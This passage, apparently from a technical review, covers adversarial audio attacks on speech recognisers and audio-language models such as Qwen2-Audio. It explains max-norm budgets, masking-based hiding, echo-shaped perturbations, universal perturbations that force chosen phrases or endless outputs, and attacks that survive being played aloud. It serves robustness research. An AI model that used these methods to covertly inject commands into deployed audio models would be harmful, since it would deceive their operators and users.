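In Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, the ℓ2 penalty tends to concentrate the noise, while the optimiser, Adam, tends to spread it evenly. For each audio sample, Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, as the formulas in Bernstein and Newhouse show. A sample with a steady gradient of 0.001 therefore moves about as far in each step as one with a steady gradient of 1.

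An example with two samples shows how the penalty and the optimiser interact. The loss, multiplied by the constant c, has a slope of 100 for the first sample and 10 for the second. Adding the penalty gives full gradients of 2δ₁ + 100 and 2δ₂ + 10, so the minimum is at (−50, −5). The table shows sign descent, which approximates Adam, with steps of 10.

| Step | δ₁ and δ₂ with the penalty | δ₁ and δ₂ without it |
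|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |
| 2 | −20, 0 | −20, −20 |
| 3 | −30, −10 | −30, −30 |
| 5 | −50, −10 | −50, −50 |

The first step is the same with or without the penalty. With the penalty, the second sample then moves back and forth between −10 and 0, around its best value of −5, while the first continues to −50. Without the penalty, both samples move together until they reach the cap. Plain gradient descent without the penalty would move the second sample only a tenth as far as the first.

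Adam therefore has the most influence on where the noise goes when many perturbations succeed and the objective doesn't favour any of them. Something similar can happen in model training. Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, analyses a linear problem with more features than examples, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Starting from zero, Adam and similar methods reach a solution in which all the nonzero weights have the same size, while ordinary gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, whose weights differ in size. The example was specially constructed and concerns weights, so it supports the argument about perturbations only by analogy.

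Adam's averages also limit the effect, because Adam moves a sample far only if its slope keeps the same sign for some time. If the slope alternates between +1 and −1, its average stays close to zero while the average of its square stays at 1. With the usual setting, which keeps 90% of the old average at each step, Adam then moves the sample by only about a twentieth of a full step.

So Adam is likely to spread the noise in an attack without an ℓ2 penalty. In the original attack on DeepSpeech, the falling cap probably matters more. Carlini and Wagner did not test this. They report the perturbation's peak and plot 500 samples of the waveform, about 0.03 seconds, neither of which shows how the noise is spread across the whole clip.

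The explanation better fits the first stage of Qin and colleagues' own attack on Lingvo, because that stage has no penalty and moves every sample by the sign of its gradient.

### When the noise does not fill the clip

The sign rule leaves a sample unchanged if its slope is exactly zero. This can happen in digital silence, where every sample is zero, because DeepSpeech's features depend on squared magnitudes and the slope of a square is zero at zero. Silent samples rarely stay unchanged, though. If PGD starts from a random perturbation, the silence contains noise from the beginning. Carlini and Wagner's attack also adds random noise during the search, which gives the silent samples a nonzero slope.

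Repeated steps may also leave many samples short of the limit. A perturbation uses its whole max-norm budget as soon as one coordinate reaches +ε or −ε, even if the others do not. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) considers only perturbations with every coordinate at +ε or −ε, on the grounds that strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their whole budget, but this does not show that such attacks push every coordinate to the limit.

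*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that with some standard step sizes, PGD on images did not reach the limit, so the effective budget was much smaller than ε. To choose a better step size, the paper treats the steps as a random walk, in which moves in opposite directions partly cancel. After T steps of size s, a typical coordinate has moved by s√T, and the coordinate that has moved furthest has gone several times as far.

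For a clip of 80,000 samples, 100 steps and a limit of 100 units, this model gives a step size of about 2.4 units. At that step size, the sample that moves furthest just reaches the limit, while a typical sample moves only 24 units. Real attacks probably push more samples to the limit, because a search that makes progress takes many steps in consistent directions. Even so, a perturbation can reach the max-norm limit while most samples stay well below it.

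An attacker can also confine the noise to one part of the recording. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes an attack that places a 0.64-second segment in front of the speech and leaves the speech unchanged. The attack clips the segment to keep its max-norm at or below 0.02. In front of a five-second recording, the segment would take up about 11% of the combined audio. For the attack to work, the model has to carry the segment's effect forward in time.

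Other attacks add noise only during the time span they want to affect. One example, in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (2025), targets systems that detect which sounds occur in a recording and when. The paper notes that noise over the whole clip tends to make attacks more effective, but also degrades the audio and can change the system's output at other times. The attack in *SoundBreak* (2026) deliberately spreads the noise across the whole recording. It optimises a ten-second perturbation under a max-norm limit and repeats it to fill longer recordings.

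Liu, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, observe that attacks on speech recognisers change every audio sample by default. Their attack on DeepSpeech changed only 75% of the samples and still produced the target phrase every time. They argue that this works because the recogniser uses context, so changes to some parts of the audio can make up for leaving others unchanged.

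The average distortion was about −47 dB, compared with the −38 dB they report for Carlini and Wagner. But they also gave more weight to the samples responsible for the remaining wrong characters and used a different penalty, so the improvement may not come from leaving samples unchanged. In the linear example above, leaving a random quarter of the samples unchanged would raise the smallest limit at which the attack works only from 100 to 133 units, or 2.5 dB. The spreading argument is therefore consistent with an attack that succeeds while leaving a quarter of the samples unchanged.

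### Evidence from audio

Direct measurements of how audio perturbations are distributed over time under different norms are hard to find. The best available evidence comes from studies of pauses in speech, where a perturbation is easiest to separate from the recording.

*On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) uses pauses in speech to detect attacks on systems that identify people by voice. The original signal is close to zero during a pause, so the altered audio there is almost entirely perturbation. Based on a plot, the paper treats the perturbation as white noise whose strength depends on the limit ε, and calculates how much high-frequency energy it adds.

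This suggests that the noise continues through the pauses, but not that every sample reaches the limit. The paper assumes that the changes follow a normal distribution, in which small changes are more common than large ones, whereas in a fully saturated perturbation every change would be +ε or −ε.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, studied what determines whether people notice such perturbations. On their demonstration page, they measure distortion separately in the vocal and background parts of a recording. Five clips have distortions of −25 to −40 dB by the usual comparison of peaks. By their proposed measure, which takes the background into account, the same clips score between −7 and −19 dB, with each clip 16 to 27 dB higher than by the usual measure.

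If the perturbation quietened in the background parts as much as the recording does, the two measures would give similar results. The gap between them suggests that the perturbation stays much closer to a constant level than the recording. This is expected under a max-norm limit, but the comparison doesn't show how evenly the noise is spread within each part, or whether an ℓ2 attack on the same clips would give a different result.

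### Evidence from images

Experiments on images have tested the effect of a max-norm cap more directly. Attacks with an ℓ1 budget usually concentrate the change in a few coordinates. Shirian and colleagues kept the ℓ1 budget but added a max-norm cap and lowered it step by step. They tested three attacks on six pairs of ordinary classifiers and datasets. For each of the 18 cases, they chose the lowest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate.

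All the chosen caps were between 2/255 and 32/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median peak change fell by 80% and the median effective support rose by 177%. The caps therefore spread the changes over more coordinates, and the attacks mostly did not need concentrated changes to succeed.

They also checked that the capped perturbations were not simply smaller. For each successful capped perturbation on one ImageNet network, they reran the attack without the cap but with the same total ℓ1 change. The cap lowered the median peak from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the effective support from 215 to 1,770 coordinates. Even 1,770 is only about 1% of the coordinates in an image of that network's usual size, because the ℓ1 budget still limits the total change. A pure max-norm limit has no ℓ1 budget.

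The attack has to account for the max-norm cap during the search. On CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded on 92% of images when the researchers enforced the cap at every step, but on only 4% when they clipped the finished perturbation instead. Clipping at the end removes part of the perturbation without replacing it, whereas a search within the cap can shift that change to other coordinates.

Networks trained to resist attacks gave less consistent results. On two networks trained against max-norm attacks, one of the ℓ1 attacks kept less than 95% of its success under every cap tested. Spreading a fixed total change over more coordinates can therefore weaken an attack on some models.

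In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) measured where attacks change an image when both the total change and the change to each coordinate are limited. They attacked ten defended image classifiers. The average change per coordinate was limited to 4/255, and the cap on each coordinate averaged 12/255. They used the gradient at the original image to rank locations by how much each affected the score of the correct answer.

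Three standard attacks put 10.6% to 11.3% of the total change in the most important tenth of the image, barely more than the 10% that an even spread would give. The limits allowed a share of up to about 30%, since the cap was three times the average change.

Shirian and Vadaei then added a term to the loss that rewarded changes in important places and penalised changes elsewhere. The share in the most important tenth rose to between 19% and 30%, and success rates rose by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best standard attack on each model. Their attack also moves each coordinate by the sign of its gradient, so sign steps can still concentrate the changes if the loss encourages it.

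Part of the gain came from the importance map's unevenness alone. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 10.2% of images without the extra term, 14.2% with a randomly shuffled map, and 19.6% with the real map. The improvement depends on the total change being limited, because every change in an unimportant place leaves less for the important ones. A pure max-norm limit doesn't create this trade-off, so an attacker has no reason to leave the unimportant places alone.

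## Does a small max-norm make the change inaudible?

A small enough max-norm makes any change inaudible, but attacks that produce whole sentences usually need a larger one. In a listening study by Qin and colleagues, people reported noise in 19% of unaltered recordings and 66% of recordings from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which caps the max-norm. They reported it in 23% of recordings when Qin and colleagues instead shaped the perturbation around what humans can hear.

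### What a single cap leaves out

The max-norm sets the same limit for every sample, however loud the recording is at that moment. Suppose a perturbation changes each sample by 100 units on the 16-bit scale. Where the speech has a typical amplitude of 3,000 units, the perturbation is about 30 dB quieter, and the speech may cover it. In a pause where the background noise has an amplitude of 10 units, it is 20 dB louder than the noise.

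The max-norm also does not account for frequency. A standard formula that Qin and colleagues use puts the faintest audible tone at 23 dB for 100 Hz and −5 dB for 3,300 Hz. People can therefore hear a 3,300 Hz tone at about 1/25 of the amplitude needed at 100 Hz, but tones with equal peaks have the same max-norm at either frequency.

The formula also shows how strict a cap must be to guarantee that nobody hears the change. If the loudest tone a 16-bit file can hold plays at 96 dB, a tone with an amplitude of one unit plays at about 6 dB. At 3,300 Hz in an otherwise silent passage, that is 11 dB above the threshold of hearing. At this volume, even the smallest change the file can store may be audible. At lower volumes a cap of a few units might be safe, but the attacks on speech recognisers in the previous section changed samples by 100 to 400 units.

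### Calculating a masking threshold

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible, especially at nearby frequencies. This effect is called masking, and MP3 compression relies on it to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't notice. An attacker can instead add sound where the recording will mask it. To do this, the attacker needs the masking threshold, which is the level at each frequency and moment below which an added sound is inaudible. Qin and colleagues calculate it in five steps:

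1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (0.128 seconds) and use a Fourier transform to find the level at each frequency.
2. Scale the levels so that the strongest is 96 dB.
3. Find the maskers. A masker is a peak that is louder than its neighbours, above the threshold of hearing in quiet, and the strongest within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that reflect how the ear separates frequencies.
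4. Work out how much each masker hides. At its own frequency, the threshold is 6.025 + 0.275b decibels below the masker's level, where b is its position in Bark. The threshold drops by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. Towards higher frequencies it drops more slowly if the masker's level L is above 40 dB, by 27 − 0.37(L − 40) dB per Bark.
5. Convert the individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet from decibels to power, add them up and convert the total back.

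A single 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz (8.5 Bark) hides sounds of up to about 52 dB at its own frequency. The table gives the thresholds at other frequencies.

| Frequency | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 6 dB | 6 dB |
| 800 Hz | 4 dB | 15 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3 dB | 52 dB |
| 1,200 Hz | 3 dB | 28 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | 0 dB | 0 dB |

An added sound of 25 dB would be inaudible at 1,200 Hz but audible at 800 Hz or 2,000 Hz. Increasing the masking tone to 80 dB raises the hearing threshold to 35 dB at 800 Hz and 57 dB at 1,200 Hz, so loud sounds mask frequencies above their own particularly well.

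The calculation has to assume a playback volume, because an audio file doesn't determine how loudly someone will play it. It can also fail when a word begins near the end of a window, because the threshold applies to the whole window, including the silence before the word, where a listener may hear the perturbation. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) model masking over time separately, so that a sound can mask others for up to 20 milliseconds before it and 100 milliseconds after it.

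### Limiting the perturbation by its threshold

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used masking to attack Kaldi, a recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of speech. At each step, they compared the change so far with the threshold at every frequency and moment. They then multiplied the gradient by a factor that shrank as the change approached the threshold and reached zero there, so that the attack made no further change. They could also let the change exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels.

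The table shows their results on speech after 500 steps. The word error rate compares Kaldi's transcript with the attacker's phrase, so a lower rate means a better attack. The last column shows how far, on average, the change exceeded the thresholds.

| Tolerance | Word error rate | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds used | 2.1% | 10.11 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.49 dB |
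| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.05 dB |

Tighter thresholds made the perturbation less audible and the attack less accurate. Even with no tolerance, the perturbation still exceeded the thresholds somewhat, partly because changing one frequency also changes its neighbours. The attacker can recover much of the lost accuracy by running the search for longer. In a separate test with up to 5,000 steps and phrases short enough for the clip, at least 91 of 100 attacks produced the exact phrase at each tolerance tested, including zero.

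Qin and colleagues turned the threshold into a penalty and split their attack on the Lingvo recogniser into two stages. The first stage does not account for hearing. It takes 1,000 sign steps under a max-norm budget that starts at 2,000 units and shrinks as in Carlini and Wagner's released code.

Stage two removes the cap and spends 4,000 steps minimising

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + α · average of max(level of δ − masking threshold, 0)

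where the average runs over all frequencies. Suppose the perturbation has levels of 20, 30 and 10 dB at three frequencies, where the thresholds are 25, 22 and 10 dB. Only the 30 dB component is too loud, by 8 dB, so the average is 8/3, or about 2.7. The attack can add another 5 dB at the first frequency without any penalty. It can also make large changes under loud speech that the max-norm cap would have clipped.

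At each adjustment, the attack multiplies the weight α, described in the second section, by 1.2 if it is succeeding or by 0.8 if it is failing. It checks for failure less often than for success, so the search has time to recover after each increase in α.

In practice, they compare powers instead of decibels, because the logarithms can make the optimisation unstable. This makes an excess of 8 dB over a threshold of 52 dB count 1,000 times as much in the penalty as the same excess over a threshold of 22 dB.

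Stage one is still necessary because it is hard to fool the recogniser while hiding a large perturbation, and a small one leaves much less to hide. The max-norm therefore helps to find a good starting point, even though it doesn't limit the final result. Lingvo transcribed the attacker's phrase exactly for all 1,000 altered clips, but transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without error.

Later work uses similar limits for other purposes. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to perturbations that protect voice recordings from cloning. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) combines a masking threshold, loosened by up to 40 dB, with an ℓ2 budget.

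Schwarzer and colleagues enforce the threshold directly in attacks on programs that remove background noise from speech. After each gradient step, they reduce the perturbation wherever it exceeds the threshold. This keeps it within the threshold, though the result isn't always the nearest allowed perturbation. In their tests, this method worked better than a variant of the penalty used by Qin and colleagues.

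### What listeners noticed

For their listening study, Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded three who failed check questions. They used 100 of the 1,000 clips and asked participants to wear headphones. Each person answered 20 questions of one type.

| Question | Unaltered clip | Max-norm attack | Masked attack |
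|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two clips sounds more natural? (chose the original over the altered clip) | | 82% | 66% |
| Is this clip identical to the original? (yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, so people who heard one clip at a time did not reliably notice the masked perturbation. They did better when they could compare the clip with the original. If everyone who heard no difference guessed, a score of 66% means that they heard a difference in about a third of the pairs. The same calculation gives nearly two thirds for the max-norm attack. A victim would rarely have the original to compare, so the question about a single clip is closer to a real attack.

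In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition*, Wang, Guo and Xie (2020) ran the same two stages on a system that identifies people by voice. They asked 30 people which version of a clip sounded more like the original. Listeners chose the masked version 69% of the time and the max-norm version 11% of the time, and had no preference otherwise. But the masked perturbations had more energy and a slightly worse signal-to-noise ratio. With them, the system identified the speaker as the attacker's target in 94% to 99% of cases, compared with 71% to 74% after stage one. The gain may come from removing the cap, from the 1,000 extra steps, or from both.

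Masking doesn't always hide the change completely. In the study by Schönherr and colleagues, listeners rated masked examples above unmasked ones, but usually below the originals. In another test, 22 people transcribed original and altered speech with a word error rate of about 12.6% for both, and none understood the hidden phrase. That result is weaker evidence of inaudibility, because people can hear noise and still understand every word.

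Since listeners had detected earlier masked attacks, Schwarzer and colleagues lowered all their thresholds, by 12 dB in their main experiments and by 16 dB for a listening test. When they lowered the thresholds by only 8 dB, they heard crackling. In the listening test, 15 audio and multimedia researchers tried to tell altered clips from unaltered ones and were right 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The confidence interval extended down to 48%, so they may have been guessing, but the sample was too small to rule out a slight audible difference.

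### The cost of surviving a room

Playing a recording in a room adds echoes, which can destroy a carefully fitted perturbation. Qin and colleagues tested this in simulated rooms. For each room, they calculated an impulse response, which describes the echoes of a single click, and used it to add the room's echoes to the altered recording. Neither Carlini and Wagner's examples nor the masked examples produced the target phrase in any of these tests.

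To make the perturbations more robust, Qin and colleagues optimised them over 1,000 random rooms. They first lowered the max-norm limit as long as the attack still worked in a single random room. Then they raised the limit by 300 or 400 units and kept optimising until the attack worked in ten random rooms at once. The table shows results for 100 clips in 100 new rooms. The correct transcript is the original sentence for the unaltered clips and the attacker's phrase for the others.

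| Version | Transcribed exactly | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 31.4% | 15.4% |
| Trained over rooms, budget raised by 300 | 63.0% | 14.5% |
| Trained over rooms, budget raised by 400 | 64.6% | 13.8% |
| Trained over rooms, then masked | 49.7% | 23.0% |

The simulated rooms made the unaltered speech harder to transcribe too, so a success rate of 63% to 65% is high. But listeners reported noise every time they heard a robust example made without masking. With masking, they reported noise 83% of the time, compared with 6% for unaltered clips. The figure for unaltered clips was 19% in the earlier study, and Qin and colleagues think it fell because hearing obviously noisy examples made the clean ones easier to recognise.

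For the masked version, Qin and colleagues penalised the perturbation's energy above the masking threshold of the original, echo-free recording. They argue this is a reasonable approximation because the room filters the speech and the perturbation in the same way. The masking stage worked for 81% of the robust examples. The rest stopped working across different rooms.

Schwarzer and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with simulated rooms. They had to loosen their limit by 6 dB, and the altered speech then crackled slightly. The simulations leave out some distortions of real playback, such as those from compression and automatic volume control.

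### Shaping the perturbation like an echo

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the perturbation sound like the echo of a room. They divide the recording into frames of about 0.2 seconds and apply a short filter to each. The filters start as a real room's impulse response, and gradient descent adjusts them, with a penalty that keeps the result close to the original recording with ordinary echo added. They then smooth the joins between frames and restore the original loudness.

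The table compares this method with two attacks that add noise to speech. The quality score is PESQ, a standard formula that predicts how listeners would rate speech. Higher scores mean better quality.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Max-norm limit | 9.9 dB | 1.18 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 22.2 dB | 2.23 |
| Echo shaping | 29.3 dB | 3.16 |

The comparison favours echo shaping because Chen and colleagues scored its output against a version of the original that already had echo, so the added echo didn't count as distortion, although a listener might notice it. They also didn't use human listeners. The max-norm attack scored low partly because nothing in a fixed-budget attack pushes the perturbation below the limit, while a penalty keeps reducing it. A smaller budget would probably have improved the score but made the attack succeed less often.

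Chen and colleagues left masking out of the comparison because earlier work had shown that simple filtering removes masked perturbations. Masking hides the perturbation in sound that people can't hear, and a defender can discard much of that sound without changing what people hear. Schönherr and colleagues saw part of this effect when they compressed their examples as MP3 files, which garbled the attacker's phrase but did not restore the original transcript. An attacker who wants the perturbation to survive such filtering may have to make audible changes.

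### Why researchers still use the max-norm

Masking thresholds describe hearing better than a single cap does, but they are harder to standardise. A max-norm of 100 units on the 16-bit scale is the same limit in every paper, whereas a masking threshold depends on the window length, the assumed volume and the formula for each masker. Researchers also adjust the finished thresholds. Schönherr and colleagues allowed changes up to 50 dB above theirs, while Schwarzer and colleagues stayed 12 dB below in their main experiments. Two attacks limited by a "masking threshold" can therefore permit very different changes.

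The max-norm is also easy to enforce by clipping, whereas a masking limit requires Fourier transforms at every step. When the perturbation has to pass through a room, no simple formula brings it back within the masking limit, so Schwarzer and colleagues had to use a second gradient descent.

A common max-norm limit lets researchers compare the success rates of different attacks or the robustness of different models. If a model resists every perturbation with a max-norm of up to ε, that guarantee also covers masked perturbations whose peak is no larger than ε. But the model may still fail against a masked perturbation that has a higher peak, even though a listener might not hear it.

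Replacing the max-norm with another simple measure wouldn't necessarily help. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), Liu, Sang and colleagues asked 200 volunteers to compare music clips with altered versions. The alterations included random noise with a max-norm between 0.1% and 1% of the clip's peak. The next table shows how well several measures matched the listeners' choices. A rank correlation of 1 means that a measure ordered the clips as the listeners did, and 0 means no relation.

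| Measure | Rank correlation with listeners |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q, a model of human hearing | 0.31 |
| Best existing measure tested, based on a music neural network | 0.44 |
| New measure by Liu and colleagues | 0.65 |

Even the model of human hearing did little better than signal-to-noise ratio, so a measure based on hearing research isn't necessarily a good guide to what people notice. But Liu and colleagues didn't use gradients to alter the music, and some of their alterations changed its pitch or speed, which can greatly worsen the signal-to-noise ratio even if the music still sounds similar. The study also didn't test the max-norm, so it doesn't show how well the max-norm would rank adversarial perturbations.

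Whether a max-norm limit keeps a perturbation inaudible also depends on how difficult the attack is. Schwarzer and colleagues cite user studies in which norm limits kept perturbations imperceptible in attacks on speaker verification and in weaker attacks on speech recognisers, such as those that change a single word. Making a recogniser output a whole chosen sentence can require a larger perturbation, and masking is most useful for these attacks.

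## How large a limit do attacks on current speech and audio-language models use?

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as well as text as input, so it can answer a question about a recording or respond to a spoken request. Several attacks target Qwen2-Audio, an openly released model with about 7 billion parameters. Its audio encoder, based on the speech recogniser Whisper, turns the sound into a sequence of vectors. The language model combines these vectors with any text and writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

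The attacker solves the same problem as for a speech recogniser, but with a different task loss and limit. Recent studies set this max-norm limit, ε, from 0.0001 to 1, on a scale where full amplitude is 1.

### Three task losses

If the attacker wants a particular reply, the loss can measure how likely the model is to write it. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, minimised the perplexity of a chosen phrase. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the phrase's tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 1 means the model is certain to write the phrase. Perplexity is also the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so minimising perplexity minimises cross-entropy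 too.

The attacker can also work on the encoder alone. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) synthesised speech of the chosen phrase, computed the encoder's vectors for it, and searched for a perturbation that made the vectors for other recordings point in the same directions, frame by frame. Because they needed no gradients from the language model, peak memory use was about half that of an attack on the whole model, and 1,000 iterations took 2 minutes instead of 7.5. An untargeted version pushes the vectors away from those of the unaltered recording.

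A third kind of attack makes the output longer, which wastes the operator's computing power. The number of tokens is a whole number and has no useful derivative, but the score of the special end token does, and the model stops only when it produces that token. A model with a 1 in 200 chance of stopping at each step produces 200 tokens on average, and lowering that chance to 1 in 1,000 raises the average to 1,000. *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) combined a term that lowers the end token's score with others that preserve the reply's meaning. Without the end-token term, the attack's success rate on one model fell from 84% to 12%.

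### The budgets on one scale

The next table converts the budgets to decibels relative to full amplitude, using 20 · log₁₀(ε), and to units on the 16-bit scale. Carlini and Wagner instead measure decibels relative to the recording's peak. If a recording peaks at 0.3, a perturbation of 0.01 is at −40 dB relative to full amplitude and about −30 dB relative to the peak.

| Aim | Model | ε | Decibels | 16-bit units |
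|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer outputs | Qwen2-Audio and two others | 0.0001 | −80 | 3 |
| A chosen phrase from noise alone | Qwen2-Audio | 0.01 or 0.1 | −40 or −20 | 328 or 3,277 |
| Worse transcripts | Qwen2-Audio | 0.01 or 0.1 | −40 or −20 | 328 or 3,277 |
| A chosen phrase, with one perturbation for all clips | Qwen2-Audio | 0.02 | −34 | 655 |
| Wrong answers about videos | VideoLLaMA2 | 0.3 to 1 | −10 to 0 | 9,830 to 32,767 |

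Cheng and colleagues used the smallest limit, assuming they follow the usual convention of setting full amplitude to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues ran the two attacks with limits of 0.01 and 0.1, and Ziv and colleagues used 0.02. *SoundBreak* used the largest limits to attack models that take in video, sound and text, altering only the sound.

Rounding to 16 bits can move a sample by up to half a unit, which is about 15% of a budget of 0.0001. Cheng and colleagues found that MP3 compression weakened their attack. A budget of 0.02 is larger than the 100 to 400 units used in the attacks on speech recognisers described earlier, in which listeners often heard noise. Ziv and colleagues call their perturbation perceptually subtle, but they support this with a spectrogram, not a listening test.

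The studies also differ in what they tested and counted.

| Aim | Clips tested | Iterations | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer outputs | 100 from each of two datasets | 200 per clip | Output reaches the limit of 1,024 tokens | 83% to 87% |
| A chosen phrase from noise alone | None | 5,000 | Output matches the phrase exactly | 100% |
| Worse transcripts | 2,000 | | Perplexity of the output is above the 99th percentile for unaltered clips | 15% at 0.01, 63% at 0.1 |
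| A chosen phrase, with one perturbation for all clips | 1,000 from each of three datasets | 30,000 | Transcript matches the phrase, ignoring case and punctuation | 73% to 93% |
| Wrong answers about videos | 2,000 | 150 passes through the training clips | A correct answer becomes wrong | 10% to 96%, depending on the loss |

### Why the success rates are hard to compare

The attacks in these tables have goals of different difficulty, so a budget of 0.0001 does not make an attack a thousand times more efficient than one with a budget of 0.1. Producing a chosen phrase requires getting every token right, but Cheng and colleagues only had to stop the model from ending its reply. On average, their perturbations lengthened the output from about 200 tokens to more than 900, and much of the extra output was silence.

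In the targeted test by Sadasivan and colleagues, the model received only the noise, with no speech underneath. The budget therefore limited the loudness of the whole sound rather than the size of a change to a recording, and the noise didn't have to override other words. The attack succeeded in all 12 combinations of three phrases, two lengths and two budgets, with ten sampled outputs for each. Since even a budget of 0.01 worked every time, the test doesn't show how small the budget could have been.

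Their untargeted test did add noise to speech, and they compared its effect with that of random noise of similar size. The word error rates below measure how much each transcript differs from the model's own transcript of the unaltered clip.

| ε | Noise | Word error rate | Share above the 99th percentile | Share above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Random | 21% | 6% | 12% |
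| 0.01 | Optimised | 28% | 15% | 33% |
| 0.1 | Random | 21% | 17% | 31% |
| 0.1 | Optimised | 55% | 63% | 70% |

At the smaller budget, optimising the noise adds only 7 points to the word error rate. Random noise gives the same rate at both budgets, even though one is ten times as loud, so part of the 21% may come from changes in the model's wording. The model puts "The transcript is" before its answer in only some examples. The success rate at 0.01 also doubles if the threshold moves from the 99th percentile to the 95th. Exact matches and token limits are less ambiguous, and random noise never succeeded by either measure in the studies by Ziv and by Cheng.

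### One perturbation for many clips

Ziv and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for each phrase, a single δ that they added to every clip. This is harder than fitting a perturbation to one known recording. Suppose the smallest perturbations that make three clips produce the phrase have sizes 0.002, 0.004 and 0.009. A perturbation that works on all three must have a size of at least 0.009 to work on the third. It will usually need to be larger, since the best perturbation differs from clip to clip.

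They trained on audiobook recordings and tested on different speech, including telephone-style recordings in three English accents and one-second spoken commands. The wake phrase "Hey Qwen" worked on 78% of the telephone-style clips and 61% of the one-second commands. Another phrase worked on 94% of the one-second commands, its highest rate across the three datasets, so clip length alone doesn't explain the difference.

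In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked the speech recogniser wav2vec 2.0 by adding noise to a three-second stretch of each recording. They limited the noise to a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB instead of a max-norm, because they consider energy a better guide to what people hear. At that ratio, the typical amplitude of the noise is a tenth of the speech's. If the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.05, the noise has a typical amplitude of 0.005 and a max-norm of at least 0.005.

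The recogniser's word error rate was about 2% without an attack. In 3 of 12 settings, a universal perturbation raised it more than PGD did, although PGD optimised the noise for each recording separately. A perfect search for each recording would do at least as well as the universal perturbation, because it could choose the same noise. The PGD runs must therefore have stopped well short of the best result. This also weakens the main comparison by Xie and colleagues, in which PGD raised the error rate to 17% and a network that used only the start of the recording and a forecast of the next words raised it to 36%.

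The number of updates can matter as much as the limit on the perturbation. With one of its losses, *SoundBreak* optimised a shared perturbation on 20,000 clips, which succeeded 2% of the time after 200,000 updates and 74% after 400,000. With 1,000 clips, the success rate reached 87% after 372,000 updates. But the results are erratic, since 300,000 updates on 2,000 clips gave 10%.

### The cost of playing the sound aloud

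Sadasivan and colleagues also played their targeted noise through a laptop's speaker and recorded it with a phone, using the larger budget of 0.1. Noise optimised only for direct input never worked. Optimising over random shifts in time didn't help, with or without added random noise. When they combined the shifts with random gaps in the frequency range, the attack succeeded in 70% of outputs, and adding random noise as well raised this to 100%.

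These rates come from ten sampled outputs per setting with one speaker and one phone, so they don't show how well the attack would work in other rooms. Changing the recorded noise's sampling rate by 20% stopped the attack completely, while the original file still worked after the same change. The test didn't include the smaller limit, so it doesn't measure how much extra amplitude playback requires.

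### When the model turns sound into tokens

In Qwen2-Audio, the encoder's vectors go into the language model as continuous values, so the gradient can pass through. Other models convert the sound into discrete tokens. For each short stretch of audio, the model compares the encoder's vector with a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook, and keeps only the index of the nearest entry. The language model then looks up its own vector for that index.

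This step blocks the gradient. Suppose each vector is a single number and the codebook contains 0 and 1. Values of 0.3 and 0.4 both become 0. The output jumps to 1 only when the value passes 0.5, so the derivative is zero everywhere else, as it is for a finished transcript.

As with the shattered gradients in the third section, the remedy is a smooth substitute. It gives every entry a weight that shrinks with its distance from the value, instead of choosing one entry. If the weights are proportional to exp(−distance/0.2), the entry 1 gets a weight of 0.12 when the value is 0.3 and 0.27 when the value is 0.4. Because the weight rises smoothly, its gradient gives the search a direction.

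Chen and colleagues used a substitute of this kind to compute the gradient and added randomness to the choice of entry. A simpler method passes the gradient across the gap unchanged, but it doesn't work here because the encoder's and language model's vectors have different lengths.

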